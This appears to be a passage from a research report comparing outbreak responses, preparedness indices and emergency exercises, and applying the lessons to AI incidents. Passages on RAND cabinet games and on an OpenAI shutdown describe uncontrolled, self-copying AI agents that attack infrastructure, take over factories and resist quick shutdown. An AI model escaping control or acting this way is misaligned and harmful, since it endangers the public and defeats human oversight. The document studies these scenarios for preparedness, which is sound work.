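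Private hospitals were a weak point in both outbreaks. In 2022, 26 of 43 early patients went first to private facilities with poor links to the national surveillance system. In 2026, a Congolese man sought care at a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May, and officials learned of the danger three days later from a community leader. Uganda had also received informal reports of suspected cases across the border.

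The response interval is a better comparison because it starts at notification, and it fell by seven days. Kayiwa and colleagues credit senior leadership, a standing task force, trained teams and stockpiled supplies. Uganda appointed an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation, and Kampala had an 84-bed treatment unit with staff ready. But Kampala also has the country's main hospital, while Mubende is a rural district. The review found that reliance on central stocks had delayed some supplies. The ministry and its partners were also reviewing their own work, and they reported slow community engagement even though they counted the response as complete after two days.

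Vaccine trials provide a cleaner test of preparation. In 2022 the first doses of a trial vaccine against the Sudan species of Ebola reached Uganda 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, too late to test them. When the same species returned in January 2025, researchers already had doses in the country and a trial plan from the previous outbreak. They began vaccinating four days after the declaration, at least 75 days sooner than they could have in 2022, largely because of this earlier work. The comparison covers only how quickly a trial could start, not whether the vaccine helped to contain the outbreak.

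### South Korea and Taiwan

In May 2015 a South Korean man who had caught MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, in the Middle East visited several clinics before anyone diagnosed him, nine days after his symptoms began. The outbreak reached 186 cases. In September 2018 another traveller arrived with the virus. He went from the airport to a hospital that isolated him, doctors confirmed MERS the next day, and nobody else caught it. Detection was much faster in 2018, but the comparison rests on one patient in each year, and the second already knew he was ill when he landed.

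After MERS, South Korea also created an emergency procedure for approving new diagnostic tests. It confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later officials met test makers, and on 4 February they approved the first commercial test. The United States confirmed its first case at almost the same time but did not authorise a large manufacturer's test until mid-March, more than five weeks after South Korea's first approval.

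The procedure alone can't explain those five weeks, because the United States had had a similar emergency power since 2004. The US health agency's own test kits were faulty, and until 29 February the rules under that power required most other laboratories to get authorisation before using tests of their own design. South Korean officials used their power to bring companies in early, and the country had plenty of capable test makers. The five weeks are a real gain in the action step, but the gain depended on the people running the procedure as much as on the law.

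South Korean officials had also held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019, in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. One participant later said that the exercise saved a lot of time in developing a test and finding cases. No one has published a figure for the time saved, and the effect of one exercise would be hard to separate from that of four years of preparation after MERS. Officials acknowledged that the scenario matched the real event so closely by luck.

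Taiwan rebuilt its epidemic response system after SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, killed dozens of people there in 2003. It created a permanent command centre that can direct several ministries in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019 officials began to inspect passengers on flights from Wuhan, and on 20 January 2020, a day before Taiwan's first case, they activated the epidemic command structure. New Zealand, also an island country but one that had not had a SARS outbreak, began to meet flights from China about four weeks after Taiwan began its inspections.

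But the inspections began almost three weeks before the command structure did, so the command structure can't have caused them. They began after an official found an online post about patients in Wuhan, which a doctor who remembered SARS had good reason to take seriously. The four weeks also didn't lead to very different results in the first year. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had 7 deaths from COVID-19 and New Zealand had about 25, both very few by world standards. Both places could also control their borders more easily than most countries.

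### Experience, borders, capacity and luck

Recent experience is the strongest alternative to planning as an explanation for the speed of these responses, since every country here had been through a similar outbreak. The two are hard to separate because countries often prepare after an outbreak, as South Korea did with its law and Uganda with its stores of equipment.

Experience alone doesn't ensure a fast response. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has had more Ebola outbreaks than any other country, the seventeenth of them in 2026. WHO learned of unexplained deaths on 5 May. A local laboratory could test only for the common Zaire species, and the result was negative. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* dates confirmation to 14 May, after samples had gone to the capital. Uganda confirmed its first case about a day after the alert. By late November Congo had 12,021 confirmed cases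 and 5,904 deaths, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). Uganda had declared its outbreak over in July, after 20 cases.

It would be wrong to credit that difference to Uganda's plans. Fifteen of its 20 patients had caught the disease in Congo, so Uganda was dealing with a series of arrivals rather than an epidemic that had been growing unseen for weeks. Congo's response teams have also worked amid fighting. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the American aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened the detection of outbreaks worldwide. A richer or more peaceful country may do every step faster whatever its plans, which is a reason to compare a country with its own past, or one step with another in the same outbreak.

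On that basis, the best-supported finding is the Nigerian fund's saving of about four days in starting a response. The estimate comes from timing a single step across many outbreaks, and responders in other countries named the obstacle that the fund removes. In the earlier example of copies that double every two days, responding four days sooner would mean a quarter as many copies. Uganda's head start on its vaccine trial also holds up, because the virus species was the same and no difference between Kampala and Mubende could account for 75 days. South Korea's five weeks can be credited jointly to the law, the officials who used it and the companies they called. Uganda's seven-day improvement in response is plausible, but the move from a rural district to the capital could explain much of it.

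Nigeria's polio centre, Taiwan's command structure and South Korea's December exercise may all have helped, but no measured time saving supports the claims made for them. None of the claims that hold up is about detection, which in Nigeria in 2026 still depended on whether a doctor treating a fever asked the patient where she had been.

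## Whether countries with better preparedness scores did better

Congo and Uganda differ in too many ways for their Ebola outbreaks to show how much Uganda's plans helped. Comparing a hundred or more countries should tell us more, because researchers can allow for differences such as wealth and the age of the population, but it requires a common score for preparedness. Two such scores existed when COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months. Whether high-scoring countries had fewer deaths depends on which estimate of deaths is used, and a study that looked at speed found that the scores made almost no difference.

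### What the scores measure

The Global Health Security Index, or GHS Index, rates 195 countries from 0 to 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, released the first edition in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country from public documents. The six categories cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure. The average country scored 40.2 in 2019, and the United States scored highest, at 83.5.

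The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary review under WHO in which a country evaluates itself and outside experts then assess it, as Maruta and Moyo (2022) explain in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The review covers 19 technical areas, and more than 100 countries have taken part. WHO meant it to show each country its own gaps, not to rank countries. Researchers who want a ranking use the ReadyScore, the average of a country's scores in the 19 areas.

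Both instruments mostly record whether a country has things such as a plan, a law, a laboratory or an emergency operations centre, and few items concern how fast these work. One exception is the evaluation's goal that an operations centre be able to start a coordinated response within 120 minutes. Public documents can show that a centre exists, but not how long its staff would take to agree on a lockdown.

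### More deaths in countries with higher scores

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the ReadyScore, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Vietnam, which ranked 50th on the GHS Index, had reported no deaths.

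Age explains part of this. In a model that allowed for other differences between countries, each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths, and neither score predicted deaths. Richer countries tend to have both higher scores and older populations. But age doesn't explain all of it, because *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) found that the index also failed to predict performance among OECD members, most of which are rich.

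The result also depends on the date of the comparison. For the larger EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

The United States became the standard example of a prepared country that did badly, and it kept that reputation after later corrections. Of 57 high-income countries, 40 had a lower death toll than the United States relative to their age structure.

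### Correcting for age and uncounted deaths

A badly prepared country could look successful because it had not recorded most of its COVID-19 deaths. Countries need laboratories and good death registers to count these deaths, and having them also raises their preparedness scores. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa.

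Excess deaths, the deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years, avoid some of this problem because counting them doesn't require testing patients. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of excess deaths for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. It divided each country's figure by the deaths the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as American rates would produce. The world average was 1.79.

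Countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths before the adjustment for age (a correlation of 0.11) and clearly fewer after it (−0.39). After a further adjustment for income per head, each 5-point increase on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a difference of about 12% of the world average.

That result holds only for excess deaths estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. When the researchers used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relation between score and deaths disappeared. Many countries have no reliable death records, so all three sources fill the gaps with models. The paper points out that the other two rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would bring back the bias towards countries that count badly. This is a fair reason to prefer the Seattle figures, but errors in the Seattle model could also produce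 a false relation. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website notes, though they did publish the check that went against their finding.

In the 2024 paper, a score 10% higher (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with 13.5% fewer infections and 15.7% fewer deaths 100 days after a country's first reported case. By 300 days the differences had shrunk to about 9% and 10%. These numbers come from the same institute, so they are not independent confirmation.

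### Income

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the modelling by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies taken separately, the relation was weaker, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant.

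Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, so comparing all 59 countries largely meant comparing richer countries with poorer ones. But splitting the sample leaves fewer countries in each group, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Jang and colleagues have therefore shown that most of the apparent benefit of preparation could come from other differences between rich and poor countries, but they haven't shown that preparation is useless.

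Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income per head in 2023, but this removes only part of the problem, because two countries with the same income can have very different hospitals and civil services.

### Trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It measured the share of people infected and the share of infected people who died, adjusted for things that governments can't quickly change, such as age, altitude and income. Neither the GHS Index nor the Joint External Evaluation, nor any of their components, was meaningfully related to either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores and low adjusted rates of both infection and death.

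Trust was associated with infection rates, but not with the death rate among infected people. The share of people who think most others can be trusted accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government accounted for 7.4%. If these relationships were causal, the model implies that raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%.

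Those numbers are large, but the study could not establish cause. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and either might be the real cause of the infections. The background factors left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

The finding may apply only partly to AI incidents. Governments needed millions of people to stay at home during the pandemic, whereas shutting down an AI system that runs in a few data centres requires cooperation from a few companies. Public trust would matter more if internet providers had to quarantine homes with infected devices.

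### Plans, exercises and command centres

The 2023 study also tested each part of the index separately. The table shows results for the parts closest to the measures in this report, with government effectiveness for comparison. All figures are adjusted for income per head.

| Item in the GHS Index | Change in the death ratio for 5 extra points | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
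| Exercising response plans | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.06 | −0.16 to 0.04 |
| Links between public health and security authorities | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Cross-border agreements on emergency response | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.10 |

Every estimate links higher scores to fewer deaths, but the ranges for exercises, operations centres and links with security authorities include zero. The range for planning only just excludes zero, and the range for the narrower question of whether a country has a national health emergency plan includes it. The estimated effect of government effectiveness is three times that of planning. This fits the idea that a plan's value depends on the people who carry it out, although an effective government is also more likely to have written one. None of the items measures delegated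 authority to order a shutdown.

A few items may even reward the wrong thing. A country gets more points if it has not recently restricted trade or travel because of an outbreak. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders in 2020 and ended up with two of the four lowest death ratios.

### Capacity that nobody used

The American case suggests another reason why scores did not match results. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) blame the country's poor results on differing state strategies, early rules that delayed diagnostic tests, and mixed messages to the public. The index gave the country credit for its laboratories, experts and plans, but could not measure whether its leaders would use them. Bollyky and colleagues likewise conclude that the scores do not account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics.

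OpenAI similarly had capacity it did not use on 27 June 2026, when it let the tests run despite an alert. An auditor with a checklist would have given the company credit for its monitoring and duty staff.

### Scores and the speed of detection

Death counts over two years depend on vaccines, hospitals and the population's age as well as on how quickly a government reacted. Haider and colleagues ran a more relevant test. They counted the days from 31 December 2019, when WHO's China office learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, to the first confirmed case in each of the 26 countries outside China that had found one by 20 February 2020.

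| GHS Index group | Countries | Median days to first confirmed case |
|---|---|---|
| Most prepared | 13 | 26 |
| More prepared | 11 | 30 |
| Least prepared | 2 | 27 |

The risk of importing the virus, estimated from air travel and the size of the outbreaks in four Chinese cities, was the strongest predictor of how soon a country found its first case. It explained 33% of the variation between countries, or 63% without Nepal, an outlier. The GHS Index added very little. The ReadyScore had a small effect, with countries finding their first case about one day sooner for every 20 extra points.

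This is weaker evidence against preparation than it looks, because nobody knows when the virus arrived in each country. A country that identified its first infected traveller the day after he arrived on 10 February would count as taking 42 days, while one that took three weeks to notice a traveller who arrived on 1 January would count as taking 22. The regression also left out every country that had not found a case by 20 February, including any where the virus was already spreading undetected.

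A country that has confirmed a case may still have missed most of its outbreak. By 24 February Iran had reported 43 cases, while a model based on infections in travellers from Iran gave an estimate of around 18,300, with a range from 3,770 to 53,470.

China's notification had also told every health ministry which travellers to check. Haider and colleagues think the warning probably helped countries to act. If so, it may have narrowed the gap between well and badly prepared countries. A country facing an unannounced disease, or a company facing an unannounced AI incident, would not have that help.

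Jang and colleagues offer some indirect support for the importance of detection. Detection and risk environment were the only two index categories significantly related to excess mortality in 2021. But the detection category mainly scores laboratories, surveillance systems and trained staff, and their model did not measure how quickly countries found cases.

A fairer test of the decision step would measure the time from a country's first confirmed case to its first restrictions, since that would not depend on when the virus arrived. The Oxford Stringency Index, which tracks government measures during the pandemic, could supply the dates. The test would also have to allow for the date of the first case, because countries hit later had more time to watch others. The 2024 results at 100 days are a partial substitute, since slow detection and slow decisions would both leave a country with more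 infections by then, but so would crowded housing.

### National cyber indices

Cybersecurity has similar rankings. The best known is the Global Cybersecurity Index, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, compiles largely from questionnaires that governments answer. It scores countries on their laws, technical bodies, national organisation, training and cooperation. Like the health indices, it can record that a country has a national response team without recording how long the team takes to get a machine disconnected.

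It is unclear whether anyone has tested such an index against the speed of national responses. The pandemic studies suggest that differences in reporting could distort a careless test. Countries with better monitoring discover and report more attacks, so comparing scores with reported attacks could make the best defended countries look the worst.

External scans of the internet would avoid the reporting problem because they do not depend on what a government notices or admits. Censys counted repaired and apparently vulnerable services after the PHP flaws of October 2026 became public. Researchers could break such counts down by country and compare the share repaired within a week with each country's score, allowing for income and for how many sites belong to large hosting companies that install updates automatically. This would test only the action step, but it would measure how quickly that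 step happened.

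## What exercises have been shown to change

The country comparisons left it unclear whether practising a response plan helps, and the index they used did not record what the practice had changed. Studies of people who took part in exercises find fairly consistently that they know the plan better and feel more confident afterwards. Hardly any of these studies timed a response. Some of the best-known exercises found serious faults that nobody had repaired when the real crisis came.

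### From discussion to live fire

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) distinguish exercises in which people describe what they would do from exercises in which they carry out the actions, usually in real time (*The role of emergency preparedness exercises*). Armed forces and cybersecurity teams also run live-fire exercises, such as Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia holds every year.

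| Kind | What participants do | What an observer can time |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario, often with days of events compressed into hours | Very little, because nobody carries anything out |
| Functional | Work from real command centres while organisers feed in simulated events | Decisions and messages between organisations |
| Full-scale | Send out real teams and equipment to deal with mock casualties | Most steps after the alarm |
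| Live-fire | Defend a training network while another team attacks it | Detection, decisions and technical action |

The organisers of a tabletop exercise decide how fast events move, so quick agreement in the exercise doesn't show how fast people would respond in a real emergency. For this reason, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises as well as checklists and response plans.

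Exercises could save time because people who have practised their roles should hesitate less, and people who have met their counterparts should know whom to call. Organisers can also find and fix faults in a plan before an incident. In an example from FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. British government guidance, quoted in CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations*, warns against "false confidence" in a written plan that nobody has exercised. An exercise can also create false confidence if participants leave feeling ready but the faults remain.

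### Confidence, and the Manchester bombing

Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed 86 studies, three-quarters of them American. After an exercise, participants knew more about procedures and felt more competent. It was not clear whether these gains lasted or improved the response to a real emergency, because only a few studies had examined this.

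More recent reviews are favourable but have the same gap. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found that cheap simulations have many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. In *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness*, Ghanawi summarises a 29-article review that described exercises as an excellent tool but recommended more rigorous evaluation.

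The 2017 Manchester Arena bombing was a rare case in which researchers could study a real response soon after an exercise. In March 2017, health staff in the city held two mass-casualty exercises. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates ran in real time, with 187 simulated casualties from a suicide bombing and shooting at the airport. Both used a new plan that fixed in advance how many patients each hospital would receive. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

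Skryabina and her colleagues later surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in England that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise rated their training higher on average than the other 50 did (3.6 against 3.1), a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 measures of training, performance and resources, including how well they had performed and how clear their roles were.

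The paper calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but that overstates them. The respondents were volunteers judging themselves three to seven months later, they knew whether they had taken part in an exercise, and nobody timed any part of the response. The survey may also have missed a real benefit. Some staff who had not taken part in an exercise said they were glad to work beside colleagues who had, and help from those colleagues would make the two groups look more alike.

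The interviews give a better reason to think that the exercises saved time. On the night, ambulance control did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the plan already set the numbers. The plan was still unfinished, and one participant said that nobody would have decided to follow it if the Socrates exercise had not shown that it worked. The researchers could not say how many minutes were saved.

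On the same night, the fire service did not reach the arena until more than two hours after the explosion. Lord Kerslake's 2018 review attributed the delay to poor communication with the police and the fire service's own caution. The public inquiry later found that an exercise in May 2016, a year before the attack, had already exposed poor communication between the police control room and the fire service.

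### Emergencies that somebody timed

Maternity wards have enough emergencies for researchers to measure whether training speeds up the response. In umbilical cord prolapse, the cord slips out ahead of the baby and may cut off its oxygen, so staff have to deliver the baby within minutes. Siassakos and colleagues (2009) studied a large British maternity unit before and after it introduced regular team training. The median time from diagnosis to birth fell from 25 minutes to 14.5. This is about as close as the research comes to measuring how much response time practice saves, though other improvements in care over the same years may explain part of the drop.

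A Dutch trial called TOSTI avoided that problem by randomly assigning 24 maternity units to a day of simulation training or to none. Complications were about equally common in both groups. The two results can both be right, because the trial measured complications instead of minutes and the effect of one day's training may fade. If it does fade, repeated practice is probably better than a single event. Staff who respond to a cord prolapse also work together every day and follow a known sequence, unlike a cloud company, a developer and an internet provider meeting for the first time during an AI incident.

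No trial seems to have randomly assigned organisations to hold a disaster or cyber exercise and then timed their response to a real event. Companies usually cite surveys instead, especially IBM's annual report on the cost of data breaches. In the 2023 edition, firms with a response team and a tested response plan took 252 days to identify and contain a breach, compared with 306 days for firms with neither. Firms that tested their plan but had no response team did nearly as well as those with both.

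Saving 54 days would be a large benefit, but the survey can't show that testing caused the gap. Firms that test their plans are probably larger and richer, with better monitoring. Across all the firms, identification took 204 days on average and containment took 73. Testing should mainly speed up containment, and a 54-day saving at that stage alone would be implausibly large. Some of the gap presumably came from faster detection, which suggests that the firms with tested plans were better at security overall. The survey also covers only breached firms that agreed to take part, and IBM sells incident response services.

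### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's readiness for a severe influenza pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from ministries, the health service, local emergency planners and prisons. The official report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 detailed lessons.

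In April 2020 the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, said officials had assured him that all of Cygnus's recommendations had been carried out. According to evidence given to the UK Covid Inquiry, only eight of the 22 lessons had been fully acted on by June 2020. The unfinished work included plans to expand social care, which had proved inadequate in the exercise. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

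Officials did carry out some of the tasks that followed Cygnus, including drafting a pandemic influenza bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the Act in March 2020, six days after the government introduced it. The draft must have saved officials some time, but the lockdown in England did not depend on the Act. Ministers imposed it under a 1984 public health law, a standing power that predated Cygnus.

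The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus back from China, and planners projected 586,000 American deaths. Participants found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough protective equipment. The Department of Health and Human Services, which ran the exercise, drafted its report in October 2019.

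The first American case of COVID-19 was confirmed three months later, and all three problems reappeared. States competed with each other for masks, and in March 2020 the lead role passed from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. No public audit seems to have tracked what happened to each recommendation. Three months was too short to build factories for protective equipment, which takes years, but officials could have settled who was in charge within weeks.

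South Korea's December 2019 exercise, which a participant credited with saving time, was much smaller than Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, and the people who held it could act on most of its lessons themselves. The two larger exercises produced lessons for dozens of organisations, and many of the lessons needed money or ministers' attention. This may explain the difference in results better than the quality of the exercises does.

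### Cyber Storm and Cyber Europe

The US Department of Homeland Security has run Cyber Storm, a national exercise on cyberattacks, every few years since February 2006. GAO found that by September 2008 the department had completed 42 of the 66 activities it had listed in response to lessons from the first exercise. Some of the rest had no completion date. The department had already held Cyber Storm II in March 2008, and GAO warned that later exercises risked repeating the lessons of the first.

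Even the 42 completed activities are weak evidence of a faster response. They included holding meetings and refining procedures, which may help, but GAO did not test whether they saved time. Cyber Storm III tested an interim version of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2010. The government did not publish the final plan until December 2016, so a fault participants found in 2010 could have stayed in the national plan for six years.

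The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began its own exercise series, Cyber Europe, in November 2010. According to the report on that exercise, 55% of the countries were not confident that they could quickly find the right person to call in another country, even with the available directories. ENISA and the member states then wrote common procedures and practised them in later exercises, and a 2016 EU law created a permanent network of national response teams.

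ENISA does not appear to have published figures on how long such a call took before or after these changes. It could collect them with little effort by having each country's duty officer call every other country without warning in each exercise and recording the times. Without these figures, it is unclear whether the network has shortened the calls a great deal or hardly at all.

### Cabinet games about rogue AI

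The exercises closest to a self-copying AI incident are four two-hour sessions that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND in 2025. They required no preparation. Each session had between 11 and 14 participants, 50 in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the last session, so in the first three, mostly analysts played the cabinet members.

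In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The second half is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. Attribution is therefore more urgent than it looks from inside a single company, because a government that guesses wrong may drive away the partner it needs. The players also found steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and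 strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government could authorise those steps in advance.

Players in all four sessions also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which systems to unplug first and relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Many of the machines would be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Players wanted a detailed plan written before a crisis, and a back channel to China. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, though nothing suggests that the games led to it.

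These findings are useful as a list of gaps, but the game can't show how long anything takes, because RAND's designers decided that attribution would need a week. They also set out to learn which playbooks the players thought the government should write, which made it likely that the players would ask for some. The analysts who picked out the main issues from the notes worked for the organisation that had written the scenario.

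Arnold, Doll and colleagues (2026) reported on seven more RAND games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to attribute the campaign and agree on a response quickly enough to be useful. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The scenario did not involve a runaway AI, so the games add little evidence about shutdowns, but they suggest that slow attribution was not unique to the first scenario.

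RAND says that future players may receive ready-made playbooks or the ability to attribute an attack quickly. RAND could test the playbooks experimentally by giving one to a random half of the groups and timing how long each group takes to agree on a response. The difference would show whether a playbook speeds up decisions during the exercise, but not whether people outside it could carry them out.

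### Exercises by governments and AI companies

CISA held the first US government tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in Virginia in June 2024, and another in San Francisco that September. Both contributed to its collaboration playbook. The exercises covered the security of AI systems, but neither included practice in recapturing an escaped agent.

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 tabletop exercise in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. China controlled the attackers, so the players did not have to shut down a system that no one commanded. *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a NATO-affiliated exercise in Estonia that used AI agents in training for offensive operations,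 which is even less like containing a runaway agent.

It is unclear how many other governments have practised for an AI incident, since they don't have to announce it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, comes closest to a count. It used public information on 24 countries and found that seven had fairly stable arrangements for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises. A country could score well on that indicator without having held an AI exercise, so the figure doesn't measure how many governments have practised. About 40% of the countries had stable arrangements for emergency response and review after an incident.

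AI companies hold exercises too, but the ones reported in October 2026 were mostly about politics. According to an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning was mainly about educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence the laws passed afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment.

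This planning may help the companies keep their licence to operate, but it won't help them stop an agent any sooner. They may also run technical drills that they don't publicise. In July 2026, OpenAI needed ten days to shut down every saved version of its research model. To get faster, it could order the same shutdown of a harmless test model, without warning the engineers, and time the response. FedScoop recommends recording how long decisions took in an exercise and making someone responsible for correcting each delay. Repeating the drill would then show whether the corrections had saved any time.

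## When the crisis is not the one that was planned for

Every playbook and exercise starts from a guess about what will go wrong, and emergency specialists disagree about how useful a plan is when that guess is wrong. Many emergency managers hold that a detailed plan settles who does what and leaves fewer decisions to make during the crisis. Sociologists who study disasters reply that real events always depart from the plan, so the ability to improvise matters more.

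### What each side claims

An official at New York City's emergency management office says in Urban Omnibus' *The Anatomy of Emergency*, "The main imperative is to follow the plans we've developed." The official adds that the middle of an emergency is not necessarily the time to think up something new. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, writes in its first findings, *Module 1 report*, that ministers who have not thought through their options beforehand may overreact or underreact and have no way of noticing.

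In *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters* (1997), the disaster researcher E. L. Quarantelli separated planning from managing. He also distinguished the demands of a particular hazard, such as sandbags for a flood, from the demands of responding to any disaster, such as sharing information and coordinating organisations. The demands of responding are much the same in every disaster, so people can prepare for them without knowing what is coming. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who studied New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, argued that responders need both planning and improvisation. David Mendonça and William Wallace, who built models of how responders improvise, wrote that improvisation is called for when no plan fits the event, or when a plan fits but nobody can carry it out.

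These researchers object to treating the written plan as the preparation, not to planning itself. The disagreement is therefore about where to spend limited time and money, and the answer depends on what responders have managed to improvise under pressure.

### Britain's influenza plan

When COVID-19 reached Britain, the government's only pandemic strategy was one that officials had written for influenza in 2011 and never updated. They believed that a country "ready for flu" would be "ready for anything". They had assured ministers for years that a separate national plan existed for SARS, but when Hallett asked for that plan, the government could not produce it.

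The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could contain a new virus, that half the population would have symptoms, and that 2.5% of those people would die. For Britain in 2020, that meant up to 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Britain scored well on international rankings of preparedness, but Hallett writes that the country was really prepared to manage those casualties.

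This assumption affected testing first. Officials who expect a virus to infect everyone have little reason to build a large system for testing, contact tracing and isolation. Britain had such a system for rare and dangerous infections, but it could handle only small numbers of patients. Its four specialist centres for airborne diseases had two beds each. Officials ran this programme separately from pandemic planning, and neither suited COVID-19.

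British officials had a warning in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never finished the work on South Korea or quarantine. Exercise Cygnus, held later that year, began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, when it was too late for containment.

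The strategy also relied on people following advice to isolate voluntarily, with legal compulsion as a last resort. It did not consider a national lockdown, so it set no trigger for one. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

| Date in 2020 | Step | Planned, delegated or invented |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Britain confirms its first cases and traces their contacts | Planned, for small outbreaks |
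| 12 March | Officials stop testing most people outside hospital | Partly planned: the strategy did not expect to contain the virus |
| 16 March | The government advises people to avoid unnecessary contact | Planned reliance on voluntary compliance, with stricter advice |
| 20 March | The Treasury announces that it will pay the wages of idle workers | Invented |
| 23 March | The government orders people to stay at home | Invented, using legal powers from 1984 |

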